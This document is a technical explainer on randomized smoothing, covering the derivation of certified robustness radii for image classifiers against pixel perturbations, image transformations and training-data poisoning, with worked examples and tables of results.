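# Randomized smoothing matched to the attack: how noise is chosen for pixel changes, image transformations and data poisoning

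## What smoothing does and what its certificate promises

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's answers provably stable when someone tampers with the input. A program makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs an existing model on each, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can only slightly change how often each answer comes up, and a theorem gives the limit. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in 2018 and 2019, then extended it to graphs, text, rotated or blurred images, and corrupted training data.

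Randomized smoothing addresses the problem of adversarial examples. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input that lies within a small distance of an ordinary input but gets a different label from the model. It gives two classic illustrations. In one, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. In the other, stickers on a stop sign make a network misclassify it, though a driver would still recognize it.

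Most early defences were training methods that withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against later ones. When one attack on such a defence fails, another may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction cannot change under any attack of a stated kind, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone with a full copy of the model.

### Putting a classifier to the vote

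The "stated kind" is the threat model, the exact set of changes the proof covers. In the standard case, the attacker may add any pattern to the pixel values, as long as the pattern's Euclidean length (its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes) stays under a limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by the full 255 steps of an ordinary image file, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

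Now take any image classifier f, a function from pictures to labels. This is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is a second function built on top of it:

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + noise) = c ) is largest.

The noise is Gaussian, drawn independently for every pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its distribution is called the smoothing distribution. The classifier g returns the class that f most often assigns to noisy copies of the picture, rather than the class f assigns to the picture itself.

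A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and adding noise with σ = 0.5 to each gives a noise pattern of length about 194, far longer than an attack of length 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these large random changes "drown out" the small malicious one. This is fair but slightly too generous, because the noise is spread over 150,528 directions and has a standard deviation of only 0.5 along the one the attacker picks. Certified attack sizes are multiples of σ because the protection depends on the attack's length relative to σ.

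### The certified radius

Suppose that under the noise the base classifier returns its most frequent class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns the same class for every perturbation with ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the bell curve to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326.

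With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius R is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. If the vote split 60 to 40, R would be about 0.13. Under this formula, R grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the bounds as depending only on the vote probability and the size of the perturbation. The formula includes neither the network's design nor the picture. Smoothing's main attraction is that it only needs to be able to run the model. By 2019, methods that verify a network exactly had reached networks of around 100,000 activations, and other certified methods needed particular architectures or a lot of customising.

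The radius R is tight in the sense that no larger radius can be proved from p_A and p_B alone, because some base classifier with those same probabilities gives a smoothed classifier whose answer changes just beyond R. (The next section derives this.) A particular smoothed classifier may be far more robust than R suggests, since the certificate ignores everything else about the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues give an example on the number line. Let σ = 1, and let the base classifier f return class −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and class 1 everywhere else. At the point 0, class 1 wins the vote with 54%, and at every other point it wins by more. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 everywhere, and no attack can change its answer. Yet the certified radius at 0 is only 0.1, because the formula uses only the 54%.

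### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so applying the theorem requires a statistical procedure based on sampling. Cohen and colleagues give two, one for prediction alone and one for certification, which takes much more computation.

To make a prediction, the program runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes. It then tests whether the two leading classes could plausibly be tied, much as one would test whether a coin is fair. If the observed split would be unlikely enough under a tie, the program returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. When two classes share all 100 votes and the tolerated error is 0.001, the leader needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with σ = 0.25 and n = 100, prediction took 0.15 seconds per image and the program abstained on 12% of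 images. With n = 10,000, it abstained on 1%.

Certification needs a trustworthy lower bound on p_A as well as a winner:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in the standard setting, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Throw those votes away and draw a large fresh batch, usually 100,000.
3. Count the fresh votes for the candidate and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its probability. This is the smallest value of p_A that remains compatible with the count at the chosen failure probability α, usually 0.001.
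4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and a radius. If it does not, abstain.

The fresh batch matters because a class that has just won a vote was probably a little lucky, so a bound computed from the same votes would tend to be too high. For the runner-up, the procedure assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class. Then p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula for the radius simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the running example, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 0.989 on p_A, so sampling reduces the certified radius only slightly, from 1.163 to roughly 1.145.

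Using a lower confidence bound for p_A greatly reduces the certified radius when p_A is close to 1. Even if all n votes go to the same class, p_A could still be slightly below 1, and the best lower bound is α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, that bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. No image can therefore get a certified radius above 3.81σ with these settings, even if the base classifier returns the same class for every input. Raising this limit takes many more samples. At the same α, a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

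Part of the ceiling comes from the confidence interval rather than the data. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that Clopper–Pearson bounds, often called "exact", are conservative. For true probabilities above α^(1/n), the bound is never wrong, so some of the permitted failure probability goes unused. His randomised version of the interval errs exactly as often as allowed and gives strictly stronger certificates, with the biggest gains for near-unanimous votes.

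The failure probability α is an upper bound on the chance that the sampling procedure, run on an input, issues a radius within which g is not stable. Voráček notes that it gives no guarantee about an individual result once it has been issued. A user who certifies a million images at α = 0.001 can expect up to a thousand bad certificates.

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time, and they certified 500 images. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Much later work tries to reduce this time, sometimes by weakening the guarantee.

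### Where the method came from

The first version of smoothing grew out of privacy research. A computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record can shift the probabilities of its outputs only by a fixed factor plus a small constant. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to images by treating an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the network's randomised scores are private in this sense, a small change to the pixels cannot move their averages much, so the top class stays the same if its lead is big enough. The paper's system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work at ImageNet scale. It added the noise in a small auxiliary network in front of an existing ImageNet model, so the large model did not have to be retrained. PixelDP certified 60% of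 images at an ℓ2 size of 0.1 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

The privacy inequalities gave a smaller certified radius than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaced them with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The paper calculated how far apart the votes before and after an attack would have to be for the top class to change. If Gaussian noise keeps the two closer than that, the prediction stands. Cohen and colleagues then found the exact bound. In the running example (σ = 0.5, a 99-to-1 vote), better analysis alone raises the certified radius from about 0.28 under the privacy bound to 0.95 under the Rényi bound and 1.16 under the exact one.

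The usual score for such a system is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a stated attack size. These are the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues from 2019, with the sampling ceiling worked out for each noise level:

| Noise σ | Ceiling on R | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
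| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but degrades the images. The abrupt zeros appear where the radius exceeds the ceiling for that noise level. The paper's summary table attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5, but this must be a slip, because 2.0 is above the ceiling for that noise level and the detailed results in the appendix attribute the figure to σ = 1.0. All the figures are approximate because each certificate has its own small chance of error. The paper's correction lowers the 49% to about 48%.

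The 49% result made the method well known, but it is now a historical result, obtained with a ResNet-50, a mid-sized network for its time. More recently, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with certification nearly ten times faster.

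These results come from classifiers trained on noisy images. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the predictions of a network trained without noise tend to be close to random on noisy images, and a vote among them certifies nothing useful. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained with the same noise they later used for voting, following Lecuyer and colleagues, who had found that leaving the noise out of training brought certified accuracy close to zero. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports the difference for a related kind of noise on CIFAR-10. At an attack size of 0.5, measured by the sum of absolute changes, one standard certificate reaches 55.7% with noise in training and 10.6% without, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten classes at random.

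### Stable, which is not the same as correct

A certificate with radius R guarantees, with the stated confidence, that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ℓ2 distance R of the input. This is useful even when the input may already have been tampered with, because if the attacker changed the image by less than R, the original lies inside the certified region and gets the same label.

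A certified label can still be wrong. With 10,000 samples per image at σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues correctly identified the smoothed classifier's majority answer on 30% of ImageNet test images where that answer was the wrong label. A wrong answer that wins by a large majority gets a large radius, just as a right one would. The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. *Trust, But Verify* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) defines a robust classifier as one that labels all nearby inputs correctly, which combines stability with correctness. Certified accuracy legitimately combines the two, but it can only be measured on a test set with known true labels. Because the true label is unknown in use, Lecuyer and colleagues also reported the share of certified predictions that are correct, for applications that act on certified predictions and send the rest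 to a person.

The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, while a deployed system uses a finite number. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can sometimes push the vote close to even, so that the prediction procedure keeps abstaining. The majority answer stays the same, but repeated abstention may still be a serious problem for a system that needs an answer every time.

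The certificate covers only small ℓ2 perturbations, so its usefulness depends on the threat model. Raising every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by one step out of 255 makes no visible difference, but it moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.52, which is outside the radius of 1.16 from the running example. The smoothed classifier may still handle the brighter image well, but the certificate no longer covers it. An ℓ2 ball is even less suited to describing a sticker on a stop sign, a camera tilted by a few degrees or a swapped word in a sentence, and an attacker who corrupts the training data doesn't alter the test image at all. Voráček calls the choice of smoothing distribution a crucial decision, determined mainly by the threat model. When the attacker does something other than add a small ℓ2 perturbation, both the noise and the proof must change.

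## Deriving a certificate for any noise and any attack

Every smoothing certificate compares two probability distributions of noisy inputs, P and Q. Adding noise to the clean input gives P, and adding the same noise to the attacked input gives Q. For Gaussian pixel noise, P and Q have the same shape, but P is centred on the clean image and Q on the attacked one. The base classifier returns the winning class on a fixed region A of noisy inputs, so the vote for that class is P(A) = p_A before the attack and Q(A) after it.

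Nobody can map the region A for a large neural network. Sampling only estimates P(A), so the proof must consider every region with that clean probability and find the smallest Q(A) among them. If this smallest value is above one half, the attack cannot change the prediction. Each attack in the threat model has its own Q, and the proof must cover them all.

### Finding the worst region

Suppose the noise can turn an image into only four noisy versions, with these probabilities:

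| Noisy version | From the clean image (P) | From the attacked image (Q) | Likelihood ratio (Q ÷ P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| b | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| c | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| d | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a noisy sample is when it comes from the attacked input than when it comes from the clean one. In the worst case, where the vote for the winning class falls as far as possible, the base classifier returns that class on samples with low ratios, which become rare after the attack. If p_A is 90%, the worst choice is a, b and c, and 60% of the vote remains. That is more than half, so the prediction is safe. If p_A is 70%, the worst choice is a and b, and only 30% remains, so there is no certificate. If p_A is 80%, the worst classifier returns the winning class on a, on b and, half the time, on c, which leaves 45%.

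The same greedy rule works for any pair of distributions. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved it in 1933 as a result about statistical tests, and the resulting limit on the vote is the Neyman–Pearson bound:

1. Work out the likelihood ratio Λ(z) for every possible noisy input z.
2. Collect noisy inputs into a set S, lowest ratio first, until P(S) = p_A. Call the ratio at which the filling stops t.
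3. Read off Q(S). This is the smallest vote that can survive the attack.

To see why no other region does worse, take any region A with P(A) of at least p_A and compare it with S. The part they share cancels. Whatever A contains outside S has a ratio of at least t, so its attacked probability is at least t times its clean probability. Whatever S contains outside A has a ratio of at most t. Hence

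Q(A) − Q(S) ≥ t · P(A outside S) − t · P(S outside A) = t · (P(A) − P(S)) ≥ 0.

Filling from the highest ratio down until the clean probability reaches p_B gives the largest vote a rival class could receive. With several classes, the certificate holds if the winner's smallest possible vote exceeds the rival's largest.

### The Gaussian radius

For Gaussian noise the greedy rule has a simple geometry. Put the clean image at the origin and the attacked image at δ, and let r be the length of δ. Dividing one bell-shaped density by the other gives

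Λ(z) = exp( δ·z/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ).

The product δ·z is r times the position of z along the line from the clean image to the attacked one. The ratio depends only on that position and rises with it. The worst region is therefore everything on the clean image's side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack.

Before the attack, a noisy sample's position along the line is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The region behind the wall must have probability p_A, so the wall stands at σΦ⁻¹(p_A). After the attack the mean position is r, and the surviving vote is

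Q(S) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ ).

This worst-case vote exceeds one half exactly when r is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved. In the running example (σ = 0.5, a 99% vote), an attack of length 1 can lower the vote to 63% at worst, and one of length 1.16 can lower it to 50%. A rival class that starts with a vote of p_B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Setting the two votes equal and solving for r gives the general formula with its factor of σ/2.

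The result depends on neither the number of pixels nor the direction of the attack. The number of pixels doesn't matter because the proof only needs the component of the noise along the attack's direction, and the direction doesn't matter because the noise is the same in every direction. For noise without this symmetry, the proof has to find the worst direction as well as the worst region.

### Noise on things other than pixels

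The Neyman–Pearson argument works for any kind of z, not only images. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the smoothed function need not be a classifier either. They define a smoothing guarantee as a distance between distributions and an allowance that depends on the vote. The majority answer stays the same whenever the distance between P and Q is within the allowance. For Gaussian noise, the distance is r/σ and the allowance is Φ⁻¹(p_A).

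Rosenfeld and colleagues apply this to a function that takes a training set and a test input, trains a model, and returns that model's label for the test input. Randomizing the training labels then gives a certificate against someone who alters them. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) describes pixel noise against pixel changes as "just one particular application" of this approach. *CRFL* (2021), a defence for federated learning (in which many participants jointly train one model), adds the noise to the trained parameters instead.

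The random quantity can also be the setting of an image transformation, such as the amount of blur. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) proves the Neyman–Pearson bound for any two distributions over transformation settings. If ξ(p) is the smallest probability that a region with clean probability p can have under attack, the prediction is certified when ξ(p_A) + ξ(1 − p_B) > 1. This again requires the winner's minimum vote under attack, ξ(p_A), to exceed the rival's maximum, 1 − ξ(1 − p_B).

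A blur that would move an image a long way in pixel space can be treated as a shift of one number. If an attacker blurs an image by an amount α and the defender then blurs it by a random amount β, the result is the clean image blurred once by α + β, where the amount is the square of the blur's width. P is then the distribution of β and Q the distribution of α + β. This works only if the attack followed by the random blur equals a single blur of the clean image. Rotation doesn't have this property, because each rotation requires estimating pixel values between grid points.

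### No overlap, no certificate

If the noise is uniform between −0.25 and 0.25 on each pixel value and an attacker raises one pixel by 0.1, P and Q are uniform over two boxes that share 80% of their volume. The likelihood ratio is 0 in the slice that only the clean image can reach, 1 in the shared part, and infinite in the slice that only the attacked image can reach. For a 90% vote, the worst region covers the whole first slice, which holds 20% of P, and takes the other 70% from the shared part. The vote therefore falls to 70% at worst, which is still a majority, so the certificate holds.

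If the attacker raises the pixel by 0.5, the boxes no longer share any volume. The base classifier could then return the winning class on every noisy copy of the clean image and a different class on every noisy copy of the attacked one. Even a unanimous vote on the clean image therefore can't certify the prediction against this attack, no matter how many samples are drawn.

Likewise, noise gives no certificate against changes in a direction it doesn't cover, however strong it is in other directions. For example, suppose a defence shifts the brightness of the whole image by a random amount. The noisy copies of an image then lie along a line in pixel space. If an attacker changes a single pixel, the copies of the attacked image lie along a parallel line, so the two sets of copies never overlap. This defence can certify large brightness changes but no single-pixel change. For the same reason,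 noise on a test image gives no certificate against corrupted training data.

Gaussian noise on every pixel always overlaps with its shifted copy, so in principle a vote close enough to unanimous would certify an attack of any length. With 100,000 votes, however, sampling still limits the certified length to 3.81σ.

### When the worst region is hard to compute

The greedy rule always identifies the worst region, but computing its probability may be impractical. The computation is often manageable for discrete noise, because the samples fall into groups with equal likelihood ratios and a program can fill the groups one after another, as in the four-row table. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of grouping in extending exact certificates beyond Gaussian noise. The computation is much harder when a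 defender draws k training examples at random from n, with repeats allowed, and then adds noise to each. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) notes that P is then a mixture of nᵏ distributions, and even its density at one point is impractical to compute.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives two methods for noise added to pixels. The level-set method cuts the noise distribution into thin shells, each of constant density. If the shells are spheres, the worst region takes a cap from each one, and the size of a cap has a known formula. Adding up the caps gives P(S) and Q(S) exactly. A program can do this once for a list of attack sizes and store in a table the clean vote at which the attacked vote would be exactly one half. It can then certify an image by looking up the measured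 vote in the table.

The level-set method is as tight as Neyman–Pearson for the one attack direction it is applied to. Without enough symmetry to show that this direction is the worst, the method gives only an upper bound on the radius, which cannot serve as a guarantee.

The differential method gives a guaranteed lower limit and covers more kinds of noise. It starts from the losing classes, which hold a share 1 − p_A of the vote and must reach one half to overturn the prediction. Let v(p) be the fastest rate at which any region with probability p can gain probability, per unit of attack size, as an attack begins. Then the radius is at least

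R = ∫ dp / v(p), taken from p = 1 − p_A to p = 1/2,

much as a journey time is distance divided by speed. For Gaussian noise, the fastest-growing region with probability p lies behind a flat wall, and v(p) is the height of the bell curve at that wall. The integral comes to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the exact radius.

A less familiar case from Yang and colleagues is noise whose density is proportional to exp(−m/λ), where m is the largest absolute entry of the noise. The attacker has a limited sum of absolute changes (an ℓ1 budget) and does best by putting the whole change into one entry. This changes the density only where that entry has the largest absolute value of the d entries, which happens with probability 1/(2d) for a given sign. The speed v(p) is therefore constant at 1/(2dλ) over almost the whole range, which gives R = 2dλ(p_A − 1/2). The factor d gives large images no real advantage, because the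 largest absolute entry of the noise also grows with d. It averages about dλ, and R never exceeds that.

The differential method can understate the radius because it allows a different worst-case region at every step of the attack, whereas a real base classifier has one fixed region. It doesn't understate the radius for Gaussian noise and some other families. The next section covers which noise shape suits which pixel attack.

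### Replacing the exact comparison with a distance

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, take a more general route, which works for arbitrary noise. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Its definition is

D_f(Q‖P) = the average of f(Λ(z)) over samples z from P,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that identical distributions have divergence zero. The method needs a number τ that D_f(Q‖P) cannot exceed for any attack in the threat model. It then forgets the actual attacks and allows for every distribution within τ of P. This can only make the imaginary attacker stronger, so any certificate that results is valid, though it may be smaller than necessary.

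Merging noisy inputs into groups never increases an f-divergence, so it is enough to group them by whether the base classifier returns the winner, the runner-up, or anything else. The next step is to find the three new vote shares, within τ of the old ones, that make the winner's lead as small as possible. If that lead is not negative, the prediction stands. This simplifies the computation, because the convex optimization problem has only three unknowns, whatever the size of the image or the network.

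*Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) examines how the choice of divergence affects how much this relaxation loses. The simplest choice is total variation, half the total absolute difference between the two densities. It equals the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between P and Q. The lowest a vote of p_A can fall to is therefore p_A − D_TV, and the certificate holds if this is above one half.

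For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the total variation is 2Φ(r/2) − 1. With p_A = 0.9, it has to stay below 0.4, so Φ(r/2) has to stay below 0.7, which limits r to 1.05. The same sum for other votes, and for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose f is u log u, gives these radii:

| p_A | Total variation alone | KL divergence alone | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 2.33 |
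| 0.999 | 1.35 | 2.35 | 3.09 |

At a clean probability of 0.99, using total variation loses nearly half the certifiable radius. The radius it certifies can never exceed 1.35, even for a unanimous vote, because total variation reaches one half at r = 1.35. This happens because total variation measures the drop for the region whose probability falls most, and that region's boundary is halfway between the clean and attacked images. A region with clean probability 0.99 has its boundary much further out, so its probability cannot fall as much.

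### Hockey-stick divergence and the way back to the exact answer

The hockey-stick divergence corrects this by giving clean probability an adjustable weight β. For β ≥ 1, it is the largest value of Q(B) − β·P(B) over all regions B. For smaller β, the standard definition also subtracts 1 − β. Setting β = 1 gives total variation. The name comes from the graph of its f, which is flat up to β and then rises in a straight line.

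Call this largest value H_β, and let B be the region where the base classifier returns anything other than the winner. B has clean probability at most 1 − p_A, so after the attack

Q(B) ≤ β(1 − p_A) + H_β.

Every β gives a valid limit, and the limit is exact when β equals the likelihood ratio at the edge of the worst region, because the inequality then becomes an equality for that region. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.99 and an attack of length 2.33, this ratio is about 15. The two terms are then 0.15 and 0.35, which sum to 0.5, where the exact certificate also ends.

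When the runner-up has its own bound p_B, the calculation uses one β for the winner and another for the runner-up. Rose and Oprea restate the result of Dvijotham and colleagues that two well-chosen hockey-stick constraints are enough to recover the exact certificate. For the certificate to be exact, the values of H_β must be exact, and a single attack should be the worst at every β. Gaussian noise meets the second condition for ℓ2 attacks, because only the attack's length matters and the longest attack is always the worst.

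If different attacks are worst at different β, combining them into one curve of H_β can weaken the certificate. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a noisy training method and an attacker who may insert or delete 100 training examples. Bounding each combination of insertions and deletions separately and taking the worst bound gives a strictly stronger certificate than using one curve for all of them.

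Differential privacy can also be written in terms of hockey-stick divergence. The fixed factor e^ε and the small constant δ in the privacy guarantee are the β and H_β of the inequality above. Each pair (ε, δ) is one point on a curve called the privacy profile, and the whole curve contains the same information as the Neyman–Pearson bound. In the running example, the privacy bound was only 0.28, against an exact radius of 1.16, because Lecuyer and colleagues used a standard approximate formula for Gaussian noise that applies only for ε up to 1. Saxena and colleagues remove this loss by proving a certificate from the full profile.

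The looser divergences are still used because they are easier to combine. If a defence adds independent noise to many items, the total KL or Rényi divergence is the sum of the items' divergences. Hockey-stick divergences don't add up this way, and combining them often takes numerical integration. Privacy researchers have written software for this, which Saxena and colleagues reuse to derive certificates against attacks that alter both training data and test inputs.

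### What "tight" means

A certificate is tight only relative to the information it uses, which for standard smoothing is the vote and the noise distribution. *CRFL* cites Dvijotham and colleagues' term for this, "information-limited" certification. The Gaussian radius is tight because, for a base classifier with a flat decision boundary, an attack slightly longer than the radius and directly toward the boundary changes the majority vote.

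The privacy profiles used in some proofs take the worst case over all inputs as well as all attacks, so a profile is tight only if some actual pair of inputs attains it. Even then, a particular training set may be safer than the profile indicates. Gaussian pixel noise avoids this problem because its distribution has the same shape around every image.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so the tight radius can be far too small for them. In the number-line example, the vote is 54% and the certified radius is only 0.1, even though no attack can succeed at that point. A flat-boundary classifier with the same 54% vote would lose votes steadily as the input moved towards the boundary. In the example, the vote rises in both directions from 0, so its slope there is zero. Measuring that slope would rule out the flat-boundary classifier and allow a larger certificate.

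Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) generalize this point in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*. They show that certificates based on the vote alone don't account for how the decision boundary curves near the input, which makes them severely suboptimal as the number of dimensions grows. They find that collecting more information about the base classifier can, in theory, overcome this problem. The information is collected only during certification, so the smoothed classifier and its accuracy stay the same. However, this adds computation to a procedure that already runs the network 100,000 times per image.

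## Shaping pixel noise for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks

An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to an image's pixel values. With a limit of 1.0, an attacker can change 255 values by 1/255 each, while an ℓ2 limit of the same size allows 65,025 such changes. The ℓ1 attacker is therefore much weaker, and a defender who faces only that attacker should be able to certify more.

Although an ℓ1 attack is weaker than an ℓ2 attack of the same size, Gaussian noise certifies the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), against both. The noise protects equally in every direction, including along a single pixel value, where the ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes are equal. Certifying a larger ℓ1 radius requires noise with a different shape.

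### Radii for single-pixel attacks

Suppose the defender draws the noise on every pixel value independently from the same symmetric distribution, and the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Gaussian noise qualifies. So does uniform noise, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −λ and λ, and so does Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak. Yang and colleagues proved the exact ℓ1 radius for this whole class:

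R = F⁻¹(p_A),

where F(t) is the probability that the noise on one pixel value is below t.

The formula is simple because an ℓ1 attacker again does best by making the entire allowed change to one pixel value, so only the noise on that value matters. The rest follows the Gaussian derivation. The worst base classifier has its boundary at a threshold t, where F(t) = p_A. Shifting the value by r lowers the vote to F(t − r), which reaches one half when r = t.

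The table compares the three kinds of noise at a standard deviation of 1, which means λ = 1.73 for uniform noise and a scale b of 0.71 for Laplace noise.

| Noise | ℓ1 radius | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−λ, λ] | 2λ(p_A − 1/2) | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Laplace, scale b | −b ln(2(1 − p_A)) | 0.16 | 1.14 | 2.77 |

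Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a vote of about 93%, Gaussian noise between about 93% and 95%, and Laplace noise above that. With uniform noise, each unit of shift removes the same share of the vote, so the radius can never exceed λ, even for a unanimous vote. With Laplace noise, a nearly unanimous vote puts the threshold far out in the tail, where the density is low and a shift removes little of the vote at first. If all 100,000 votes agree, the usual confidence bound gives a radius of about 6.3 for Laplace noise and 3.81 for Gaussian noise.

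### Shifting a solid body

Adding uniform noise to every pixel value is the same as picking a random point in a cube. The defender could instead pick the point from any other solid body of the same volume. An attack shifts the body, and the vote can change by at most the volume that ends up outside the old position. For a short shift, this volume is the length of the shift times the area of the shadow the body casts in that direction. The attacker chooses the allowed shift that makes this volume largest, so the defender wants the body for which that largest volume is smallest.

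This is easy to check in two dimensions, with bodies of area 1 and a small shift. The numbers give the largest area uncovered per unit of attack size:

| Body | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Square with sides along the pixel axes | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Disc | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Square standing on a corner | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The upright square has a shadow of length 1 along an axis and 1.41 along a diagonal. But a diagonal shift of ℓ1 size 1 has a Euclidean length of only 0.71, so the product of shadow length and shift length is 1 in both directions, and the ℓ1 attacker does equally well in either. The ℓ2 attacker can move the full Euclidean distance of 1 along the diagonal, and the disc is best against that attacker.

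Physicists call these optimal bodies Wulff crystals, after George Wulff, who proposed in 1901 that a crystal takes the shape with the least surface energy for its volume. Yang and colleagues connected them to smoothing. The Wulff crystal is a cube for ℓ1 attacks and a ball for ℓ2 attacks, in any number of dimensions.

For non-uniform noise, the relevant shape is a surface of equal density. This is a sphere for Gaussian noise and the higher-dimensional version of the square on its corner for Laplace noise. This explains the order of the radii in the column for a 60% vote, where uniform noise gives the largest radius and Laplace noise the smallest.

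Neither it nor the optimality theorem of Yang and colleagues explains the column for 99%. The theorem compares symmetric densities whose equal-density surfaces enclose the same volumes. Among these, the density with Wulff-crystal surfaces gives the best radius for inputs that the smoothed classifier only just gets right, with p_A slightly above one half. The theorem doesn't cover larger votes. It also doesn't rank uniform noise directly against Laplace noise, because their surfaces enclose different volumes. It only shows that reshaping the surfaces of Laplace noise into cubes could improve the radius for barely won votes. How well a network can classify images under each kind of noise is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

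### Which noise certifies more images

Yang and colleagues trained networks with each kind of noise at a range of strengths, matched by variance. They certified with the usual 100,000 samples per image, then reported the best certified accuracy that any strength achieved at each radius. On ImageNet, against ℓ1 attacks, the results were:

| ℓ1 radius | Laplace | Uniform | Uniform with stability training |
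|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 48% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 39% |

Stability training also penalizes a network when its outputs on the clean and noisy copies of an image differ. The Laplace networks in the table didn't have this advantage, so the fair comparison at radius 1.0 is 40% against 49%. Other noise with cube-shaped surfaces only matched uniform noise.

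Laplace noise gives much larger radii at a 99% vote, but uniform noise still does better because the defender can choose σ. Certifying a radius equal to σ takes a vote of 79% with uniform noise, 84% with Gaussian noise and 88% with Laplace noise. Uniform noise requires the smallest majority for any radius up to about 1.5σ, and a defender can always stay in that range by using stronger noise. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, reran the CIFAR-10 experiments at radii from 0.5 to 4.0. The best classifiers stayed in that range: with ordinary noise training, the best σ for uniform noise was always between 0.8 and 1.2 times the radius.

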